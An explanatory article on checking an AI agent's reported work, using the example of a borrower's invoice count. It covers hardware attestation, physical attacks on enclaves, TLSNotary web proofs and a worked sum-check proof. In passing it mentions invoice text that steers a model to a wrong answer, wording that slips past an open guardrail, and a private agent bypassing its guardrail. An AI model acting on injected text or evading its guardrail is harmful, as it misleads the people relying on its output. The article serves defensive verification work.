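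The same 64 bytes can also settle who holds the key for signed receipts. When the program starts, it generates a key pair and puts the hash of the public key in a report. It can then sign a receipt for every step with the private key, which never leaves protected memory. One attestation covers the whole chain of receipts, and the borrower doesn't have the key needed to forge a receipt.

### Joint reports for processors and GPUs

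The matching script needs only an ordinary processor, but large language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that shields their memory from the host and encrypts data travelling to and from the main processor. The GPU also signs a report of its own firmware and settings. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a cluster design that includes this report in the machine's combined report, so a verifier checks the GPU's and main processor's evidence together. Trust still depends on the main processor, and the GPU's report is of little use if the processor's is false.

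Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built such a joint report with an Intel TDX machine and an NVIDIA H100. For one question to a language model, the evidence consists of

h(q), h(M), h(T), h(r) and the GPU's report,

where h is a hash function, q is the question, M is the model's weights, T is the tokenizer that turns text into numbers, and r is the response. At start-up the machine and the GPU agree on a session key, which ties everything that follows to that particular GPU. If the borrower assigned an ordinary GPU instead, the GPU's report would be missing and the lender would notice. The researchers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, on the assumption that the hardware itself works as described.

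Hashing the weights accounts for most of the added time. With Llama-3.1-8B, a 15-gigabyte model, one question took 43.3 seconds with the extra evidence and 14.5 seconds without it. The system hashed the weights only once per session, so a session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227. Producing the Intel and NVIDIA reports took about a second in both cases. All of these runs used the same confidential machine, so the figures leave out the time that confidential mode itself adds.

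An agent may also work through more data than fits in protected memory. The borrower could then change a record on disk after the program had hashed it and before the program used it. PAL\*M closes this gap by hashing each record as the program reads it. Programs often read records in random order, so the system multiplies the hashes together, which gives the same answer in any order:

MSH = ∏ h(dᵢ ‖ i) mod q,

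where dᵢ is record i, h here turns each record into a number, and q is a 2,048-bit prime. Including the position i exposes any attempt to switch two records. Each record takes about 2.5 milliseconds, so 10,000 invoices would take about 25 seconds. The invoice job doesn't need this, because its file fits easily in memory and an ordinary hash of the whole file takes a fraction of a second.

### The invoice job in a confidential machine

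The borrower could run the whole agent in one confidential machine: the matching script, the loop that calls tools, and a downloadable model on a confidential GPU. The lender would receive the number 37, the root k and the joint report. If every check passes, the agreed script and the agreed model turned the file with root k into 37. The borrower can no longer type in a number, alter the script, log a run that never happened or use a cheaper model on the 400 unclear invoices. The borrower also doesn't have to show the lender the invoices.

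If the agent consults a hosted model, as in the original set-up, the attestation shows only that the program sent its question to the provider's address and used the reply, not which model wrote it. The bank's replies also come from outside the TEE, but a program in the TEE can make the connection itself and attest to what it received.

The attestation does not help with false dates, missing invoices or a script that counts its 90 days from the wrong date.

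### A private agent behind a public guardrail

Many developers will not publish their agents, because the prompts and tools are what they sell. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes how to attest just the guardrail of a private agent, a filter that screens the agent's tool calls or responses. The developer puts an open-source guardrail into a public wrapper program, which the TEE measures as it loads. The wrapper then loads the private agent as secret data, which the measurement does not cover, and all of the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper.

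A valid report shows that a response came through that exact guardrail, but it gives the user no information about the agent that produced the response, including whether the same agent produced earlier ones.

The researchers tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1. They ran it in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, so a user has to trust Amazon to measure the code and protect the signing key. The guardrail Llama Guard 3 screened for unsafe content, and a second guardrail, Loki, checked factual claims by searching the web.

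| Task | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Response in the content tests | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Response in the fact tests | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

Response times varied widely between prompts, so the percentages are rough. Each attestation added 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. A separate attestation for each of the 800 logged actions in the invoice job would add about 78 seconds, so attesting a signing key once makes more sense. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, while one big enough for the same agent without a TEE cost about one cent. Most of the difference arose because the enclave had to hold all its software in memory.

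The checks caught every simulated attack, whether the researchers changed a line of the guardrail, a byte of the attestation or the response itself. But the guardrail itself, Llama Guard, caught only 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail and find wording that gets past it. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail altogether, so the researchers suggest keeping only prompts private. They warn developers not to advertise a valid report as proof of safety.

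Another weakness of the test set-up was that Llama Guard ran on an outside service, OpenRouter, rather than in the enclave. The report therefore showed that the wrapper had consulted the service, but the user had to trust the service to run the right model. The researchers leave the user to decide whether to trust it.

The same division could work for the lender. The borrower would keep its prompts secret, and a public wrapper would read the invoice file, record every model answer and do the final count.

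### The cost of confidential GPUs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential mode slows language models. They ran each workload with confidential mode on and off, on a server with an Intel TDX processor and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs.

| Model and workload | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, serving software as shipped | 1 | 34–39% |
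| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, serving software as shipped | 1 | 2–3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 | Under 1% in the main test, 6.5% in the worst case |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, inputs of about 4,000 tokens | 8 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, inputs of about 32,000 tokens | 8 | 2% |
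| Training a 41-billion-parameter model | 8 | 13% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% |

GPUs calculate almost as fast in confidential mode as they do normally, and the delays come from moving commands and data between chips.

Each command from the main processor to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, the serving software issued about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which would add roughly 2.2 milliseconds per step, close to the measured delay of 2.28 milliseconds. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Qwen3-8B lost so much speed because of a related delay, in which the GPU had to wait for each new token to be copied back to the main processor. A software patch that keeps this copying from holding up the GPU reduced the loss on a single GPU to below 1% in most tests.

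When a model is spread over several GPUs, the traffic between them is also encrypted, and no patch removes the resulting slowdown. The slowdown matters most when a model reads a lot and writes little, as with the 400 invoice questions, where the model reads payment details and replies in a line or two. A model small enough for one GPU would avoid it.

The training slowdown reached 24% when the 41-billion-parameter model used FP8, a lower-precision number format, because FP8 sped up the calculations but not the encrypted traffic.

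Asad and Grunseid did not measure start-up or attestation times, and they assumed the hardware was secure. They work at Confidential.ai, which develops confidential-computing software and so has an interest in low figures. But the paired runs and the published 34–39% result make the benchmark more credible.

### Faulty code and secret code

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is sound. As Asad and colleagues point out, a program with a hidden back door also has an accurate measurement. The report describes the software at launch and does not change if someone takes control of it later. For example, an invoice could contain text that steers the language model towards a wrong answer, and the lender would receive the same valid report. Someone therefore has to read the code, but the measured image includes an operating system as well as the script, and few lenders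 would read all of that themselves.

The difficulty is greater when the code is secret. If the borrower bought its matching software from a company that does not publish the source, the lender gets the hash of a program it cannot read. Identical hashes would still show that the same program ran in March and April. An independent auditor could also read the code under a confidentiality agreement and sign the hash of the approved version. AMD's reports can include the hash of the auditor's key, so the lender would need to recognise only the auditor, not every new version of the software.

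The reviewer can also be a public program that runs inside the TEE, examines the secret software there and releases only its verdict. Chantasantitam and colleagues do this for language models in what they call a proof of evaluation. The TEE runs a secret model on a test and attests to hashes of the model, the test and the score. With the test data in memory, this increased Llama-3.1-8B's running time on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, only from 7.73 to 7.93 minutes.

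For the invoice job, the lender could supply 500 old invoices with known answers. The reviewing program would run the secret matching software on them and attest to the software's score and hash. If the report on the real job contained the same hash, the lender would know that the software it had tested also did the counting.

The review is the weak point. Software can get 500 test invoices right and the next one wrong, especially if its author has seen the test. A language model could read the source code instead, but it might miss a fault or be misled by comments the author planted. Running the review inside a TEE lets the lender inspect the reviewer when it can't inspect the software. This is useful, particularly if many lenders use the same public reviewer and someone has tried hard to fool it.

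### Physical access to the machine

All of this depends on the hardware keeping its keys secret. According to Asad and colleagues, a user of AMD's design must trust AMD's manufacturing, its handling of the root keys, its firmware, and whoever physically holds the machine. In a cloud, the company that holds the machine usually runs the hypervisor too. The design protects customers from the company's software but assumes that its staff will not tamper with the chips. The borrower in the invoice job may keep the machine in its own office, where nobody would stop it from trying to tamper with them.

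Research from 2025 and 2026 shows how much depends on that assumption. According to Intel (2025), the WireTap attack used physical access to learn secrets from memory protected by SGX, an older Intel TEE. Battering RAM also required physical access, and it defeated both secrecy and integrity in SGX and potentially, according to AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, in SEV-SNP. TEE.fail requires physical access and control of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). It lets an attacker obtain secret keys from current Intel and AMD designs and, as SC Media reported, undermine NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root secret behind a chip's signing keys on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. An attacker with that secret can forge the chip's reports.

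The manufacturers treat physical attacks as outside their guarantees. AMD plans no fix for Battering RAM, and it said the same of TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel (2025) also kept its position after TEE.fail. A patch has closed the first of the flaws that Shen and Qin used. AMD has sometimes done more than its guarantee requires. According to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it released extra protections in December 2025 against another attack that needs physical access.

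A stolen attestation key is the worst outcome for the lender, because a borrower that has one can forge a report without running the agreed program. It can enter the right measurement, insert the hash of any count it likes, and sign the report.

Asad and colleagues think the physical attacks confirm that such threats belong outside the guarantee. That is fair to the manufacturers, who never promised to stop them. But the lender cannot tell from an ordinary report whether the exclusion matters in its case. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) observe in *Proof of Cloud* that the report identifies the processor and the software but not where the machine is. They put the cost of recent physical attacks at under $1,000, which a borrower at risk of losing a large credit line could easily afford.

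### Firmware, location and a second manufacturer

The lender can reject reports from machines with old firmware. For one flaw in SEV-SNP, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the minimum version a report should show: 0x1D for its EPYC 7003 processors, 0x1C for the 8004 and 9004 series, and 0x5 for the 9005 series. Newer reports also contain flags that show whether particular protections are active.

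These checks help against flaws that an update can fix, but not against stolen keys. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged Intel report from the TEE.fail research that contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. A lender would have caught that forgery by comparing the measurement with the published build, but the forger could have copied the right measurement. On the first-generation AMD chips, the EPYC 7003 series, someone with the root secret can forge reports for any firmware version, including the newest. A cautious lender would therefore refuse these chips whatever version they report.

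To guard against physical attacks, a verifier needs evidence of where the machine is. Rezabek and colleagues obtain it from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that records which software a server started. A cloud company can issue certificates for the TPMs in its own data centres. Their system collects an attestation from Intel's TDX and a signed statement from the TPM, then compares measurements that should appear in both. Without this comparison, the borrower could take a genuine TPM statement from a rented cloud server and combine it with a TDX attestation from a machine in its own office.

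The researchers built the system on Google Cloud and proved, in a formal model, that the link to the TPM holds even if the host's software is malicious. The method needs measurements made after launch, which AMD's SEV-SNP does not yet record. If the link fails, the lender still has an ordinary attestation.

The lender must now trust the cloud company as well as Intel. The borrower would have to trust it too, because a host can still learn something from the timing and pattern of memory access even when the data is encrypted. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This argument is convincing for the invoice job, because the cloud company has no interest in whether the count is 37 or 52, but it is much weaker if the operator under examination owns the data centre.

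The lender could also require the same count from an Intel machine and an AMD machine, so that a flaw in one company's firmware would not be enough to fool the lender. But TEE.fail affected both companies' processors, so a borrower with both machines in its office could attack both. The machines might also use GPUs from the same manufacturer, which could share a flaw. A language model can give different answers on different hardware, so the lender would have to decide how much disagreement to accept. A second manufacturer is most useful for the matching script, which should give exactly the same result on both machines, and when the machines are in data centres that the borrower does not control.

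## Proofs of what outside services returned

Attestation suits programs the borrower can run on the right hardware, but many agents do little on their own machine except pass text between web services. In the invoice job, the borrower doesn't control the model provider's computers or the bank's. Both companies could run their services in TEEs and send an attestation report with every reply, but the borrower can't make them do so. Web proofs can authenticate the replies without the companies' cooperation.

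### Why a recorded session proves nothing

Websites encrypt their connections with a protocol called TLS. When the agent connects to the bank, the bank sends its certificate and signs part of the opening exchange, called the handshake, so the agent can check that it has reached the bank. The handshake also gives both sides the same secret session keys. Each side then uses those keys to encrypt its messages and to compute a short tag for each one, which the other side checks to detect changes made in transit.

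As with an HMAC, anyone who can check the tag can also make one. The borrower has the session keys, so it can write "second payment received", encrypt it, compute a valid tag and pass the result off as the bank's reply. The bank signed only the handshake, not its answers. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares a session that someone ran alone to a screenshot, which its owner could have edited. No later calculation can prove that the reply is genuine, so a witness has to take part while the session is running.

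### Sharing the session keys with a notary

TLSNotary is an open-source system from a research lab at the Ethereum Foundation. It adds a witness, the notary, and never lets the borrower hold the complete session keys during the session:

1. The borrower's software connects to the bank, which sees an ordinary connection.
2. The borrower and the notary each get a share of the session keys.
3. Together they encrypt the request and decrypt the reply, and only the borrower learns the text.
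4. The borrower commits to the text, and the notary signs the commitments along with one to the bank's identity.
5. The borrower later reveals chosen parts to the lender, which checks them against the notary's signature and the bank's certificate.

A simple way to split a key k is

k = k₁ ⊕ k₂,

where k₁ is the borrower's share, k₂ is the notary's, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Either share alone looks like a random string. To use the key without putting it back together, the two sides rely on secure two-party computation, which calculates a result from two secrets without revealing either one. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) explains the building blocks, including garbled circuits. In a garbled circuit, one party encrypts every step of a calculation so that the other can carry it out without seeing the values inside.

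According to TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase*, the borrower cannot build requests or forge replies alone, because the notary withholds its share. The notary learns the session time, message lengths, number of round trips and encryption method, but not the text of the messages or which server the borrower contacted.

The lender could also act as the notary. It would then not need to trust anyone else, but it would have to be online for every session, and only the lender could rely on the evidence. An insurer, for example, could not rule out that the lender and the borrower had invented the session together. An independent notary's signature is more useful to outsiders if they trust the notary.

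### The bank's payment records

The request about invoice 4,112 contains a payment reference and the borrower's access key. The reply contains the customer's name, an account number and a list of matching payments. The borrower would reveal the bank's web address, the reference and the list with only one payment in it, and hide the rest. The lender could then rely on the bank's answer without having to trust the borrower's log. Unlike a signed receipt, this requires nothing new from the bank.

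The amount of data the borrower must upload depends heavily on the number of sessions. TLSNotary estimated about 25 megabytes per session, plus 10 megabytes for each kilobyte sent to the server and 40 kilobytes for each kilobyte received. A kilobyte sent therefore adds 250 times as much to the upload as a kilobyte received. A one-kilobyte request for a 100-kilobyte bank statement would take about 39 megabytes. Looking up the 400 payments in separate sessions, with a one-kilobyte request each time, would take about 14 gigabytes. The agent should therefore ask for one long statement if the bank's service allows it.

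TLSNotary may not work with some banks. Its *Introduction* lists proof of a bank transfer among its uses, but the system supports only TLS 1.2, an older version that most servers still accept. PSE's *TLSNotary*, a status page from the lab that develops the system, listed work on TLS 1.3 as paused. The first beta version came out on 14 November 2026. If banks adopt handshakes that resist quantum computers, they will pose a further problem, because nobody has yet worked out how to run those handshakes jointly, according to IPTF, an Ethereum privacy project.

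### Faster sessions through a proxy

Joint sessions are slow on ordinary connections. In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), a one-kilobyte request with a two-kilobyte reply took 14.5 seconds over a simulated cable connection, 10.4 over mobile 5G and 3.6 over fibre. Before the session started, the borrower's side had to upload about 30 megabytes of garbled circuits, which took about 52 seconds at 5 megabits per second and one second at a gigabit.

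TLSNotary also offers a proxy mode, which took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds on the same connections. The notary forwards the encrypted traffic between the borrower and the bank and keeps a copy. The borrower has the full session keys this time but cannot change the notary's copy. As TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) explains, the borrower then proves in zero knowledge that it derived the session keys correctly from the handshake secret, that those keys fit the closing messages of the recorded handshake, and that the tags on the bank's recorded replies match the same keys.

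The proof is valid only if the notary was really connected to the bank. Someone who controls the network between them could redirect the traffic to a fake server. The bank also sees a connection from the notary's address instead of the borrower's, and may block it. TLSNotary recommends joint sessions for financial proofs.

A TEE proxy is faster still, because a program in the TEE makes the connection, reads the reply and attests to it. But that program handles everything in plain text, including the borrower's access key to the bank. Grigor and colleagues point out that some attacks leak data from a TEE without letting the attacker change what the program does. In such an attack, the lender could still rely on the proxy's reports, but the attacker would have the borrower's key.

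Some companies accept that risk. Peer, an application for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, moved its payment checks from web proofs to a TEE in 2026. According to TLSNotary, this cut the time from about 30 seconds to under one. TLSNotary admits that it is not neutral and would have preferred Peer to stay with web proofs.

| Arrangement | Who connects to the bank | Who can read the reply | What could produce a false proof |
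|---|---|---|---|
| Joint session | The borrower | The borrower | A dishonest notary |
| TLSNotary's proxy mode | The notary | The borrower | A dishonest notary, or control of the network between notary and bank |
| TEE proxy | The program in the TEE | The borrower and the program in the TEE | Broken hardware security or faulty proxy code |

### A different proof for each component

An agent usually needs several kinds of proof, and the lender has to know which ones to expect. In VET, a framework that Grigor and colleagues published in December 2025, an Agent Identity Document lists the model and every tool, along with the information needed to check each one's proofs, such as a notary's public key. The hash of the whole document serves as the agent's identity, so the borrower cannot replace a notary's key with a friend's without changing that identity.

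A document for the invoice job might look like this:

| Component | Proof | The proof holds if the borrower cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Matching script | Hardware attestation | Extract the processor's attestation key |
| Hosted model | Web proof with notary A | Corrupt notary A |
| Bank's payment service | Web proof with notary B | Corrupt notary B |

The document also contains hashes of the small programs that turn the agent's text into web requests and extract text from the replies. The lender needs these hashes to check that the pieces fit together. For example, if the bank returned one payment, the model's next request must also show one payment. To hide such texts, the borrower would need a further proof that they match. Grigor and colleagues suggest how to build one but do not develop the idea.

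They then prove a composition theorem. Suppose each component's proof system accepts honest runs and is sound against a certain class of adversaries. The combined system is then sound against

Adv(agent) = Adv(model) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ … ∩ Adv(tool n),

where Adv(x) is the class of adversaries that the proof system for x withstands, and ∩ means that an adversary must belong to every class. The proof works by contradiction. If the lender accepts a false output and all the pieces fit together, at least one of the component proofs must be a forgery. If the borrower can forge any single proof with probability at most ε, it can forge at least one of N proofs with probability at most Nε. That is still negligible for the 800 model and bank calls in the invoice job.

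So the whole system is secure only against adversaries that every component resists. Suppose the borrower can extract the processor's attestation key but has no influence over either notary. The bank's replies and the model's answers are still authentic, but the borrower can forge the script's output and therefore the final count. Adding three more notaries for the bank would not help. The lender should focus on whichever component the borrower could attack most easily, here probably the machine in the borrower's own office.

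### Measured delays

Grigor and colleagues timed calls to five hosted models, each with a 500-byte prompt and a one-kilobyte reply. The machines were in Google's data centres, about five milliseconds from the notary. The table gives the average time per call in seconds.

| Model | Direct | TEE proxy | Notarised, first call | Notarised, 32nd call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
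| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The TEE proxy added at most about 20% to the time a call took, while notarising the first call typically added 15 to 80%. By the 32nd call of a conversation, notarised calls took roughly two to seven times as long as direct ones, and almost eight times as long for the smallest model. The paper's summary gives a typical slowdown of less than three times, but only Claude Sonnet was still below three at the 32nd call.

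Calls slow down because the agent resends the whole conversation to the model each time. The joint session therefore has to carry more data with each call, and it takes longer to prepare as its capacity grows. The researchers' software prepares the next session while the model is still answering, but a fast model leaves little time for this. The delay in seconds differs much less between models. Notarisation added between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds to the 32nd call for all five.

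Opening a new session for each message was itself an improvement over using one long session, which needed about 9.8 seconds of preparation for six messages and then ran out of capacity. The short sessions needed about 1.5 seconds at the start and lasted for all 32 rounds.

An agent can shorten a long conversation by summarising older messages. For the invoice job, it is easier to start a new conversation for each of the 400 questions, since they are independent. At the first-call rates, notarisation would then add four to eight minutes, provided the software prepares each session in advance. According to TLSNotary's figures, an office with a slow connection would wait much longer.

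Grigor and colleagues also built VeriTrade, a trading agent that attaches proofs to each decision. It fetches market prices through a TEE proxy because the prices are public. It requests a decision from Claude Haiku 4.5 in a notarised session because the prompts and access key are secret. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model call also went through the TEE proxy. The extra 1.6 seconds hardly matters for an agent that trades periodically.

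### Payment on proof and chains of proofs

*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes using web proofs to decide when an agent gets paid. The client's money stays in escrow while the agent works. TLSNotary receipts cover the task hand-over, the model call and the call to the outside tool. These receipts, a TEE attestation and a token containing a hash of the agent's instructions and tool settings together form a Proof of Task Execution. A group of validators checks the receipts, and an escrow contract on a blockchain pays the agent once the proof's Merkle root is in place.

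The required evidence depends on the sum. Below $10, the token and a simple receipt are enough. Between $10 and $1,000, the agent needs notarised sessions, and above $1,000 it needs several notaries or an additional TEE attestation.

*TessPay* is a specification and reports no measurements from a working system. It treats running the agent in a TEE as a defence against instructions hidden in the agent's inputs. This is too optimistic, because an attestation does not reveal such instructions. Goenka and colleagues leave assessing the quality of results to future work, so an agent with all the right receipts could be paid for a wrong answer, such as 37 when the correct answer is 52.

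The proofs in VET do not show when a session took place, so a borrower could present an old one again. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses recursive proofs to show the order of steps. Each step produces a zero-knowledge proof that the agreed program ran correctly, and that program also checks the previous step's proof. If the last proof is valid, all the earlier steps happened in the stated order.

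Lin and colleagues built a chain of five proofs and the contracts that register agents on a blockchain. One proof matched the operator's face to a stored template, one checked the agent's settings, and three covered turns of a task. On an Apple M1 computer, each proof took between 15 and 40 seconds to make and at most 93 milliseconds to check. Lin and colleagues write in their appendix that the proofs have a constant size, but the measured ones grew by about 250 kilobytes per step, from 238 kilobytes to 1.2 megabytes. If that continued for 800 steps, the last proof would be about 200 megabytes, and making all the proofs would take more than eight hours.

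The appendix also specifies a check on TLS sessions, which the reported measurements do not cover. The program would verify the server's certificate, derive the session keys, decrypt the reply and check its tag. But the borrower supplies the recorded session and has the keys, so it could complete a genuine handshake with the bank, write its own reply, and encrypt and tag it with those keys. The forged reply would pass every check in the specification. The design therefore needs a notary or some other witness to the traffic, even though its zero-knowledge proofs are sound.

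### Dishonest notaries, faulty services and false records

A notary that colludes with the borrower can sign a session that never happened, and so can a thief who has the notary's key. Running the notary in a TEE makes both attacks harder. In tests by Grigor and colleagues, the TEE increased the total time for 32 rounds from 136 to 152 seconds, and the notary still could not read the session. They also suggest splitting the notary's role among several organisations, but TLSNotary considered that impractical as of June 2026. The lender can instead require separate signatures from several independent notaries, for example two of three. The borrower would then have to corrupt two of them to fake a session, but an honest borrower would have to repeat its queries for each notary.

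The theorem also assumes that every outside service behaves as specified. A web proof of a model's answer would be valid even if a reseller had substituted a cheaper model. The lender should name the bank's exact web address in advance, because a borrower can set up its own website and obtain valid web proofs of whatever that site displays.

Finally, even an honest bank's records can mislead. The borrower could pay an overdue invoice itself through a friendly company, and the bank would truthfully report that the money had arrived. The borrower's own accounting system would be an even weaker source.

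The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) is working on this last problem. It announced its launch on 9 November 2026, with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a manufacturer's agent considering an unfamiliar supplier. The supplier's agent makes claims about production, emissions and finances based on confidential records. CCTI plans to develop attestations that tie such data to its source, and proofs that combine them without disclosing the data.

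The best source for confirming an invoice is probably the customer who received the goods. Requiring that customer's signed confirmation would expose an invoice the borrower made up, as long as the customer is a real company and not helping the borrower.

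## How a zero-knowledge proof of a computation works

A zero-knowledge proof could show that the matching script ran correctly, even on a machine the borrower fully controls. The lender would not have to trust a processor manufacturer or a notary. The borrower's software turns the run into equations, and the lender checks them at a few random points.

### The statement, the witness and the guarantees

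*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) describes a proof as showing that someone knows a private input w for which F(x; w) = y, where the function F and the values x and y are public.

| Term | In words | Formally |
|---|---|---|
| Prover | The party making the claim | An algorithm that takes F, x, y and w and sends messages to the verifier |
| Statement | What the prover claims | "I know a w for which F(x; w) = y" |
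| Witness | The private data that makes the claim true | Any w for which F(x; w) = y |
| Completeness | An honest prover can always prove a true statement | If F(x; w) = y, the verifier accepts with probability 1 |
| Soundness | A dishonest prover almost never gets a false statement accepted | If no w gives F(x; w) = y, the verifier accepts with negligible probability, whatever the prover sends |
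| Zero knowledge | The verifier learns only that the statement is true | A program without w can produce messages that the verifier cannot tell from the prover's |

To keep the invoice example simple, suppose the script does the whole count. The borrower is the prover, F is the script together with the rule for building the Merkle tree, x is the root k, y is 37, and the witness is the invoice file.

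Soundness as the table defines it is too weak here. There are far more possible files than SHA-256 hashes, so some other file almost certainly has root k and a count of 12, although nobody could find it. Proving only that such a file exists would therefore be useless. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) makes the same point about passwords and calls for a proof of knowledge. Formally, a program that can run the prover repeatedly must be able to recover a witness from it. Most practical systems are SNARKs, or succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. "Argument" means that false proofs may exist, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing.

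### From a script to equations

Proof systems calculate in a finite field. The simplest kind contains the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and addition and multiplication wrap around at p. If p is 97, 60 + 45 gives 8. Real systems use far larger fields.

Logical operations can be written as arithmetic on zeros and ones. In Thaler's translation, "y and z" becomes yz, "not y" becomes 1 − y, and "y or z" becomes y + z − yz. The equation u(u − 1) = 0 restricts u to 0 or 1.

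Comparisons are harder because numbers in a field wrap around and have no natural order. Suppose invoice i is tᵢ days old and the borrower must set oᵢ to 1 if that is more than 90 days and to 0 otherwise. The borrower also supplies a number rᵢ for which

oᵢ(tᵢ − 91) + (1 − oᵢ)(90 − tᵢ) = rᵢ,

and writes rᵢ in 16 binary digits to show that it lies between 0 and 65,535. For an invoice 120 days old, oᵢ = 1 gives rᵢ = 29. If the borrower enters oᵢ = 0, rᵢ has to be −30. In a large field that is p − 30, which doesn't fit in 16 digits. If uᵢ is 1 for an unpaid invoice, the number of overdue invoices is the sum of all the products uᵢoᵢ.

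A file of 10,000 invoices produces many thousands of such equations. To check them together, the lender rearranges each one into the form cᵢ = 0, multiplies each cᵢ by its own random weight and adds up the results. The total is zero if all the equations hold, but if any fails, the total is zero only with probability 1/p.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, presents a translation that adds squares instead. This works for ordinary numbers, whose squares are never negative, but in a finite field nonzero squares can add up to zero. With p = 97, for example, 1² + 22² = 485 = 5 × 97, which counts as zero. Gabbay chose this version because it is easier to explain and notes that practical versions differ.

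The lender now has to check long sums, which the sum-check protocol lets it do with little computation. *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) argues that the fastest proof systems are those that use this protocol most fully.

### A sum-check over four batches

Suppose a smaller invoice file has four batches, with 5, 5, 7 and 10 overdue invoices, or 27 in total. Number the batches in binary as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Only one polynomial with no squares or higher powers takes those four values:

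g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + 5.

The polynomial also has values at points that don't correspond to any batch, such as g(20, 11). If the borrower changes even one batch count, the polynomial changes at almost every point, so checking a random point is a good way to detect cheating.

The borrower claims that the four values add up to 27. All the arithmetic is modulo 97.

1. The borrower adds over y only and sends g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 7X + 10.
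2. The lender puts in X = 0 and X = 1 and checks that 10 + 17 = 27.
3. The lender picks a random challenge, 20, and calculates 7 × 20 + 10 = 150, which is 53.
4. The borrower puts 20 into g and sends g(20, Y) = 60Y + 45.
5. The lender checks that 45 + 105 = 150, which is again 53.
6. The lender picks a second challenge, 11, and calculates 60 × 11 + 45 = 705, which is 26. It compares this with g(20, 11), which is also 26, and accepts.

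Suppose the borrower claims only 22 overdue invoices. The honest first message would add up to 27, so the borrower has to send a different one, such as 6X + 8, which passes because 8 + 14 = 22. This line meets the true one, 7X + 10, only at X = 95. At the challenge 20, the false line gives 31 instead of 53, so the borrower must now defend a second false sum. It sends 9Y + 11, which passes because 11 + 20 = 31 but meets the true line only at Y = 64. At the challenge 11, this line gives 110, which reduces to 13. Since g(20, 11) is 26, the lender rejects the claim.

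The borrower would have escaped only if the lender had happened to pick 95 in the first round or 64 in the second. The chance is just under 2/97, or about 2%. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves the general bound

md / |F|,

where m is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any variable, and |F| is the size of the field. A file of 10,000 invoices needs 14 variables, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. With d = 3 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the bound is about 10⁻³⁷. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* contains a computer-checked proof of a slightly looser bound (*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024)).

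The borrower has to work through every term of the sum, while the lender reads one short polynomial per round and evaluates g once. Each extra variable doubles the number of terms but adds only one round, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) has language models act as the prover for sums of at least 2²⁸⁸ terms. No computer could add that many terms one by one, so the model has to exploit their structure. The verifier still needs at most 400 rounds.

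### Matrix products and lookup tables

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. To check a claimed product C = AB, the lender can pick a random vector v and compare Cv with A(Bv). According to Thaler's textbook, a wrong product passes this check with probability at most 1/|F|, where |F| is the size of the finite field used. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

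Sum-check reduces the work further. If the matrices become polynomials in the same way as the batch counts, then

C(r, s) = Σₖ A(r, k) · B(k, s),

where r and s are random points and k runs over the columns of A, numbered in binary. For the same matrices, 12 rounds reduce the sum to a single value of A and a single value of B.

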